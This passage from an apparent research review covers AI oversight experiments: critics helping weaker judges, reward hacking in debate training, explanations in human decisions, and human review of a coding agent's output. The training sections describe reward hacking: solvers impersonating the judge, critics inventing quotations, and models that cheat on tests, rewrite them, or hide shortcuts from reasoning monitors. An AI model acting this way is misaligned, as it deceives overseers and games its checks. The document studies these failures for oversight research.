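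The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison overstates how much a critique helps someone review a given answer, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some reviewers who saw critiques may also have accepted problems that weren't there.

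McAleese and colleagues mostly measured the quality of the reviews, not whether someone made the right decision afterwards. An invented bug is harmless if the reviewer deletes it, but it causes an oversight failure if it leads the reviewer to reject good code. To count how often reviewers reject sound outputs and accept flawed ones, an experiment needs to include both kinds and record a verdict on each output.

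### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues ran a critique experiment in May 2026 with models as judges. In each of five pairings, the stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy of that model acted as critic. The weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. The code task had 976 programming problems, and hidden tests showed whether each solution worked. The logic task was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

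Elasky and colleagues call their method debate, but the critic was free to agree with the answer, so the method is closer to critique as defined here. The main baseline was a consultancy in which the solver defended its own answer.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognizes correct and incorrect answers. For each of the two labels,

F1 = 2 × (answers rightly given the label) / (answers given the label + answers that deserve it)

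and macro-F1 is the average of the two. As an example, suppose 70 out of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who accepts 63 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 30 incorrect ones is 78% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.71.

The table gives the judge's macro-F1, multiplied by 100, in four conditions. The figures come from the team's June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

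| Task and models (solver and critic / judge) | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Answer with solver's defense | Full exchange with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
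| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

In the first three pairings, the full exchange beat the solver's defense by about 14 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no significant difference, and the data make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely. The result for the larger Qwen models depends partly on the instructions to the judge. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic and reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

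A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges' verdicts after seeing only the critic's opening statement matched their verdicts after also seeing the later replies 94% to 99% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding by Arnesen's team that the chance to reply adds little. The benefit also didn't come merely from giving the judge more text. On code, adding a second solver with its own answer and defense did not significantly help the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse.

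### A better judge or just a stricter one?

In the three successful pairings, false acceptances were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with a critic than with consultancy, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. The judge's sensitivity therefore improved, because a stricter threshold alone would also have raised false rejections.

In the experiments with the larger Qwen models, about 74% of the solver's answers were correct. With a critic, the judge's accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points and its balanced accuracy by 14.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. The judge must therefore have accepted almost the same share of correct answers as before and rejected about 28 percentage points more of the incorrect ones.

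Opus 4.5 behaved differently when the solver didn't defend its answer. On its own, it rejected too many correct answers. After one critique, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct answers and about 9 points more of the incorrect ones. The critic helped here mainly by endorsing correct answers that the judge couldn't confirm alone.

A commenter on the June update objected that macro-F1 is higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models by calculating what random guessing would score at each condition's acceptance rate. The guessing scores differed by about one point between conditions, far too small a difference to explain a gain of 14 points.

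### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because the critic was in all five pairings.

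The team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, 88% to 100% of these transcripts showed such signs, whether the judge heard from a critic or only from the solver. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 82% with only the solver's defense to 31% when a critic was added, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it fell from 67% to 53%.

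The best evidence for the first condition comes from an extra experiment that changed only the judge. The team kept the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. When shown only the answer, the 122B judge scored 80.1, compared with 66.1 for the 35B judge. With one critique, the 122B judge scored 84.7, almost exactly the same as the 35B judge. The critique therefore raised the weaker judge's score by 18.5 points and the stronger judge's by 4.6. In this report's terms, a critic helps with reading to the extent that it reads better than the judge does.

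The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show what happens when only one holds. Elasky and colleagues treat their account as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and they note that the successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Judges may also have mostly copied the critic. A judge who copies would improve where the critic is better and stay the same where it isn't, which is the pattern in the table. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic. In the June update, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop would occur even without copying, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But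 the authors say the judge is probably often just "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check for itself.

A judge who copies an honest, more capable critic gives better verdicts. But as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, a judge who completely trusts a mostly truthful model looks accurate while providing no oversight. Measuring accuracy with a cooperative critic therefore doesn't show whether the judge checks the critic's claims or copies them. The difference would appear only if the critic tried to mislead the judge.

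The update also adds three pairings on mathematics and reports that critics helped in five of the eight pairings overall, but this count depends on the baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 75.0 when given just the answer, 68.2 after only the solver's defense, and 74.6 after a full exchange. The critic seems to have undone the damage from a persuasive defense without raising the score above the answer-only baseline. Compared with that baseline, a single critique clearly raised the score in four of the eight pairings.

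### Training a model against a critic

In those experiments, nobody trained the models to win. Training matters because a model rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. A critic might prevent this by pointing out bad answers before the judge rewards them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in August. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favor, and the critic's was the share against, so six votes in favor gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

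The table shows the highest accuracy that the solver reached on questions outside its training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with verified answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verified answers. The gain at the peak is only two percentage points, and the stated confidence in it is probably too high because the analysis treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

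The results after the peak matter more, because on a task without verified answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable after the peak, and the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

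When the solver trained without a critic, its tricks were often crude. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not develop when the solver trained against a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic had this effect.

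*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study with just ten questions, had a similar result. It approximated training by having a model write up to 20 answers to a programming question and keeping the one that did best with the judge. With no critic, choosing from more answers raised the model's success with the judge but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting for more successful critiques brought only small gains that weren't statistically significant.

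### Why the critics needed a word limit

The positive result in Kenton's study depends on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments until it won on almost every question, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post about the paper that accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

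The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the finished answer and can adapt its attack, whereas the solver has to prepare for any possible objection. The critic also gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is right. Some critics were told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack.

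Even with the 150-word limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They also pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped. Explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words, so a limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge can also prevent the critic from correcting the judge's reading.

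Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less worried by dishonest critiques than one might expect, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. The critic can therefore argue as hard as possible regardless of the truth, like a defense attorney. This makes sense if the goal is to train a good solver, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to decide whether to accept a particular answer and needs to know whether the critic's objection is valid.

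### Critics that learned to mislead the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, using Qwen3-30B as the debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critics learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. For example, they insisted that a correct solution wasn't a complete proof. When critics had two turns, they learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer answer.

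After the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it accepted the critic's objections and rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

Yet the solver kept improving, and with the weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. This is probably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is then five times as likely to be rewarded, so training favors correctness, but an overseer who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject 90% of correct solutions.

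The comparison is preliminary because it rests on one run per condition, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the instructions for the critic conditions than on those for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues point out that the questions, unlike their own, were also easy for the debaters from the start. But Kenton and colleagues' critics also took over until the researchers limited the length, so harder questions alone probably don't solve the problem.

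Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing a critic if the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Kenton's study found some evidence that a right of reply can help. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic started making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. A made-up quotation gives the judge false evidence, which is a different problem from a bad interpretation of a real quotation. Letting the solver reply kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the solver's accuracy.

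Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from replies, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win. Those critics mostly erred by endorsing bad answers and seldom made up objections, so replies had less to correct.

In a last experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found models that could detect flaws without stating them. In this experiment, a critic rewarded for getting the truth across still had trouble changing how the judge read the solution.

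## Explanation experiments in which a model gives its reasons

A critique attacks an answer, whereas an explanation accounts for it. How much an explanation helps an overseer depends on what it discloses.

### Evidence, reading or confidence

In the code-review example, the model could explain in several ways why it would hold the change back.

| What the explanation discloses | In the code example | Divergence it could expose |
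|---|---|---|
| What the model used (highlights, citations) | A link to the failed test | Evidence: the reviewer finds a log they never opened, or notices one that the model never opened |
| How the model read it (a rationale, written reasoning) | "This test rarely fails on sound code" | Reading: the reviewer learns that the model trusts the test more than they do |
| How sure the model is (a confidence score) | "67% likely to be defective" | A difference in belief, but not whether it comes from evidence or reading |

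These kinds overlap. For example, highlighting usually marks the words that most influenced the model, so it shows something about how the model weighed the text as well as what was in it.

None of them includes the model's action rule, but a reviewer can infer a little about it from a recommendation and a confidence score together. For example, if a model holds a change back at 67%, its threshold must be below that.

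### More acceptance, whether the model is right or wrong

Many early experiments used models that were far more accurate than the people they advised, so anything that made people defer to the model, including blind trust, raised people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

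Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for reviews or a short written argument for logic questions. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who saw highlights as well were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

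Average accuracy stayed flat because two effects cancelled out. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, so people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each person judged 50 reviews, of which the AI got 42 right and 8 wrong. Someone who accepts one more right answer and one more wrong answer keeps the same score, but their acceptance rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for right answers and 12.5 points for wrong ones. That larger rise matters for oversight because an overseer's job is to catch wrong answers.

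This looks like the lower criterion that Benk and Miller measured when they added an explanation to a recommendation. But the verdicts fit a failure at any of the three stages. The highlights may have persuaded people, or people may have demanded less evidence before agreeing. Highlights can also affect what people see. Bansal and colleagues describe a book review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If only the praise is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there and miss the criticism. The explanation then creates an evidence gap, even though the reader had the whole review.

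To counter this, the team also highlighted the case for the other answer, either always or only when the AI was unsure. The second version made people agree less often with the AI's uncertain answers but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right answer without it.

The LSAT explanations amounted to a written consultancy. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option in the style of the arguments for the right one, so the AI's wrong answers came with competent arguments. Showing readers arguments for two options was no better than showing them an argument for one. The judges in Arnesen's debate experiment did gain from reading both sides, but they couldn't see the story, so a second side gave them more evidence. The LSAT readers could already see the whole question.

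People still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw an expert's highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations improve oversight.

### Making people think first

Perhaps people accept explanations without engaging with them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate savings and flavor similarity for each. The ingredient list shows what the AI saw, so if it leaves out the rice, anyone who looks at the photo can tell that the AI missed it.

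The team compared this plain explanation, and a version with a warning when the AI was unsure, with three designs meant to make people think:

- People had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They chose an answer alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their choice.

As a group, these designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with the plain explanations. But people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

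The designs were supposed to improve how people read the explanations. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the designs also made people follow fewer correct suggestions. At least part of the effect may therefore come from people applying a stricter criterion for accepting suggestions.

### The cost of checking

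Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and many won't check if checking takes about as much work as doing the task.

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer without checking it earns 40 cents on average. If the task is easy and people value the effort of solving it at 5 cents, solving it themselves leaves them 45 cents, so they do better that way with or without an explanation. If the task is hard and they value the effort at 20 cents, solving it leaves only 30 cents, so they accept the AI's answer.

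If the model also gives an explanation, checking it takes 3 cents' worth of effort. One time in five the check fails and the person has to solve the task, which adds 4 cents' worth of effort on average. Checking is then worth 43 cents, more than blind acceptance. If the reward falls to 30 cents, blind acceptance is worth 24 cents and checking only 23, so people go back to accepting answers blindly.

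The team tested such predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in earlier studies. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to check. People also relied less on the AI when a correct answer paid more. In the last experiment, they put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

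In these cases the person may not have misread anything. They can know exactly how often the AI errs and still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The failure occurs at the evidence stage, since they never saw what was wrong with the answer, but the cause is their decision not to check. A more detailed explanation could make this worse because it would take longer to check.

### Explanations as something to check

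*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that how well it describes the AI's reasoning is mostly irrelevant.

Their main example is also a maze, where the question is whether any route leads to the exit. If the AI just answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws a route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This resembles a class of computer science problems in which finding a solution may take extremely long but checking one is quick, such as coloring a map with three colors so that no neighbors match.

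The same type of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to establish his birthplace, but a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to show that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be damning.

Fok and Weld use a simple case to show how much checking could achieve. If a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong, their combined accuracy is

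*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's. An AI that is right only 10% of the time would still raise a person from 80% to 82%. With the figures for beer reviews, 84% and 82%, the formula gives 97%. Bansal's participants reached 88% or 89%. The gap overstates what highlights failed to deliver, because people and the AI probably struggle with some of the same reviews, but it suggests that highlights provided little real checking.

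A check can often settle a question in only one direction. If an explanation gives a route that crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. In code review, a reviewer can confirm a bug by running a failing input, but it is much harder to confirm a reason for thinking the program is sound. On such tasks, critiques have an advantage over explanations because they can point to something the reviewer can test.

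The question also affects what the person can check. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI must name the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, since another exit could be nearer, but that showing the shortest route to each exit will.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build on this idea and ask how much confidence a series of small checks can give. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements chosen at random. If one of 20 requirements fails, a single check will find it 5% of the time, so the organizer may have to check them all.

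A check can also find a conflict where there is none. If the organizer has a 2% chance of making this mistake on each of 20 requirements, a correct schedule passes only about 67% of the time. Adding checks therefore reduces false acceptances but makes a good output more likely to be rejected.

### Does the argument fit the results?

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 study-task combinations. They judged that the explanations made verification possible in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the person and AI also did better together when the AI gave only recommendations and confidence scores.

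The theory fits the results almost too well. The authors themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, which isn't always obvious. LSAT questions have right answers that one person should be able to demonstrate to another, yet in the table the authors classify the written arguments for them as impossible to verify and interactive rationales for two other sets of multiple-choice questions as verifiable. The theory would be easier to test if researchers measured how long people take to check an explanation, and how accurately they do it, before running the main experiment.

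A larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and explanations made no significant difference. These results are compatible with the theory but don't test it, because they average over tasks that are easy and hard to check and so can't show whether explanations help on the easy ones.

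Several results suggest that verification isn't always needed. The confidence scores in Bansal's study gave people nothing to verify, but people who received them with the recommendations beat both the AI and people working alone. Everyone with help saw both, so the study can't separate their effects. On book reviews, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, although they hurt on the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. This learning helped with later answers, whereas Fok and Weld's argument covers single decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which discussing cases with a language model improved people's decisions on graduate admissions, which rarely have a checkable right answer.

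Being able to check an answer isn't enough to stop people from accepting a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fact-checking, a task in which people can often look up the answer. Explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. The maze experiments suggest this happens because people check only when it seems worth the effort.

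So the argument is strongest as an account of why most explanations fail to improve single decisions. It may also offer the least hope for the tasks that most need oversight. For instance, Fok and Weld think explanations can't make most medical decisions verifiable, which would include a radiologist's decision whether to accept an AI's prediction.

They also question how researchers count failures. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is the better policy, even in the rare cases where it is wrong. Studies that grade each acceptance by its outcome would count those cases as over-reliance. Each is still a false acceptance, but the person's reading and action rule may both have been sound.

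### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. For example, how the AI found a route through the maze doesn't affect whether the route is valid.

Faithfulness matters much more when the overseer wants to know what the model was doing. Suppose a coding model makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test, but its written reasoning describes fixing the bug. A reviewer who reads this reasoning may agree with every step and conclude that the model sees the problem as they do. But they have compared their own reading with one the model only claimed to have. The substitution test does not work here either, because an experimenter who relies on this text for the model's reading will give the reviewer the wrong one.

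Written reasoning can still be very informative. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested whether one model can read another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and catch it gaming coding tasks. GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini this way, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The weaker overseer benefits here because the stronger model writes down what it is trying to do.

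Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can make it less likely to disclose the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

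Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common during this training. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become about 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

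This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The overseer may be reading the text correctly in such a case. The training has removed evidence the overseer used to have, and better judgment about the remaining text won't bring it back. The remaining evidence is in the work itself, such as the rewritten test.

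Reasoning can also become unfaithful without a penalty aimed at cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained models on tasks they could cheat on. In runs with a KL penalty, a common term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. One possible reason is that honest-sounding reasoning stays close to what the original model would have written, so only the solution has to change.

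Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with more control could presumably leave out more of what an overseer is looking for.

### Tracing a bad description to its source

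Researchers can derive explanations from a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own account. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Another language model then reads texts that activate a feature and describes what the texts have in common. A description can be misleading because the model that wrote it made a mistake or because the feature has no clear meaning.

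*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people tell these apart. It covers 16,384 features from the open model Gemma-2-9b, with descriptions from three language models. A person first checks whether two similar features divide a single concept arbitrarily, then judges whether the descriptions match the texts that activate each feature. If they don't match, the person decides whether the descriptions missed a real pattern or there was no pattern.

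The first step can reveal problems that no single description shows. For example, one feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description could be accurate without revealing this arbitrary split.

Three experts each spent about two hours labeling a small sample, and a simple classifier extended their labels to the rest. By these labels, 45% to 51% of all features were well explained. Most of the failures came from the features themselves, usually because a feature responded to texts with nothing in common. The classifier's labels were unreliable, but the experts, labeling by hand, also traced 80% to 89% of failures to the features. The system chose which features the experts saw, so their sample wasn't random. Retraining the autoencoder might fix failures that come from the features,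 but rewriting the descriptions would not.

This is a rare case in which people traced faulty explanations to a step in the process that produced them, but only the broad pattern is reliable. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them had prepared with help from a language model. Individual experts had macro-F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect, and an automatic rule based on description scores had 0.36. Combining all three experts' labels raised the experts' score to 0.62. The automatic rule was worst at noticing meaningless features and accepted 58% of them as well explained.

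The descriptions could also mislead the experts. One expert read the models' shared description before looking at the texts. For a feature described as "missing", this expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as faulty. On a closer look, the texts contained phrases like "citation omitted", and the description was right. The same expert had to reverse two other judgments. The two experts who studied the texts first showed no sign of this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence before the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues had used the same order in one of their designs, which asked people to choose an answer before seeing the AI's.

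## Studies that follow human reviewers from looking to deciding

Most experiments on explanations record only people's answers and ratings, which can't show at which stage someone went wrong. Other studies observe the steps between looking and deciding, or control what people see and ask for their beliefs separately from their decisions.

### Reviewing a coding agent's work

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct on two tasks, failed a required check on two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect on the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

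One of the 72 hidden-defect tasks had no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71 and handed over faulty code in 43.

One of the tasks was to total each member's bill from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should have a balance of zero, but the code would report $50. Anyone who tried that case could see that something was wrong. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work might not reveal the defect, and testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it.

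The researchers used activity logs, messages to the agent and participants' own test code to reconstruct how far each review got. They didn't use the three stages, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| How the review fell short | Misses | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Used only the required check | 6 | Evidence |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning an example | 23 | Evidence |
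| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | Evidence |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Reading |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Action |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the reviewer never produced evidence that exposed the defect. The split depends on how the researchers classified people's behavior. When a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data, the two sets of classifications agreed 75% of the time.

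The four misses in the last row are action failures in which participants knew about the defect but didn't manage to repair it. Reviewer C's failure was different, because he or she thought the code was probably broken and approved it anyway. Cases like Reviewer C's would be hard to spot in this experiment, because participants never stated the probability of a defect. But their confidence ratings suggest that such cases were rare. After 34 of the 43 misses (not necessarily the same 34), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

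People's confidence barely indicated whether they had missed the defect. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

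### What changed in the second round

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed many more hidden defects the second time.

| Hidden-defect tasks in which participants | Round 1 (of 36) | Round 2 (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognized the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
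| fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes one defect in each round that someone fixed without a targeted test.)

People were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were more often useful. They also read the results better, recognizing the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. After accounting for differences between tasks, the increases in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increase in producing the evidence was not (p = 0.078).

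Everyone got the feedback, so the improvement may have come from either the feedback or practice. The feedback didn't make people's confidence more accurate. Their average confidence on hidden-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

### The stages form a loop

In the count of 34, testing is classed as a way to get evidence, but reviewers don't choose tests at random. To try a full refund, a reviewer has to suspect that the code might mishandle refunds, and that suspicion already involves a reading of the task. The main objection to sorting failures by stage is that people's beliefs determine where they look, and what they see there changes their beliefs. Gaube and colleagues include this loop in their account of oversight. If they are right, the 34 misses weren't purely failures to see.

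The objection is most convincing for the five reviews that tested unrelated risks. Those participants were looking for problems but were wrong about where to find them. The six reviews that used only the required check may have gone wrong because participants decided not to make the effort. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more. The 23 generic reviews could have gone wrong for either reason.

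Other results from the study also fit a loop. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, perhaps because experienced programmers know better what tends to go wrong. A recent failure may also have made people briefly more suspicious. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task whose code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

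One reply is that we can still define the stages by what was on the reviewer's screen. If no output had exposed the defect by the time the reviewer handed over the code, the miss belongs to the evidence stage, whatever led the reviewer to choose the wrong tests. We can apply this rule without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. It also suggests a possible remedy, because an automatic test of refunds would show the wrong balance even to someone who had never thought about refunds.

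That remedy would probably have helped. Participants recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence of it. At the same rate, they would have recognized about 29 of the 34 remaining defects if they had seen evidence of them. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who thinks of testing a refund also knows what the result should be. A fair estimate would require showing the revealing output to randomly chosen reviewers, which is the first step of the substitution test.

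The reply fits this study less well than it first appears to, because the faulty code was also in the editor. A careful reader could have found the defect without running anything. If having the code on screen counts as having the evidence, most of the 34 misses move to the reading stage. The result would then resemble what Sun and colleagues found on two tasks, where AI monitors had the evidence in front of them for most of the problems they missed. Anyone who defines the stages by what was on the screen therefore has to say whether the evidence is the faulty line or a test result that exposes it.

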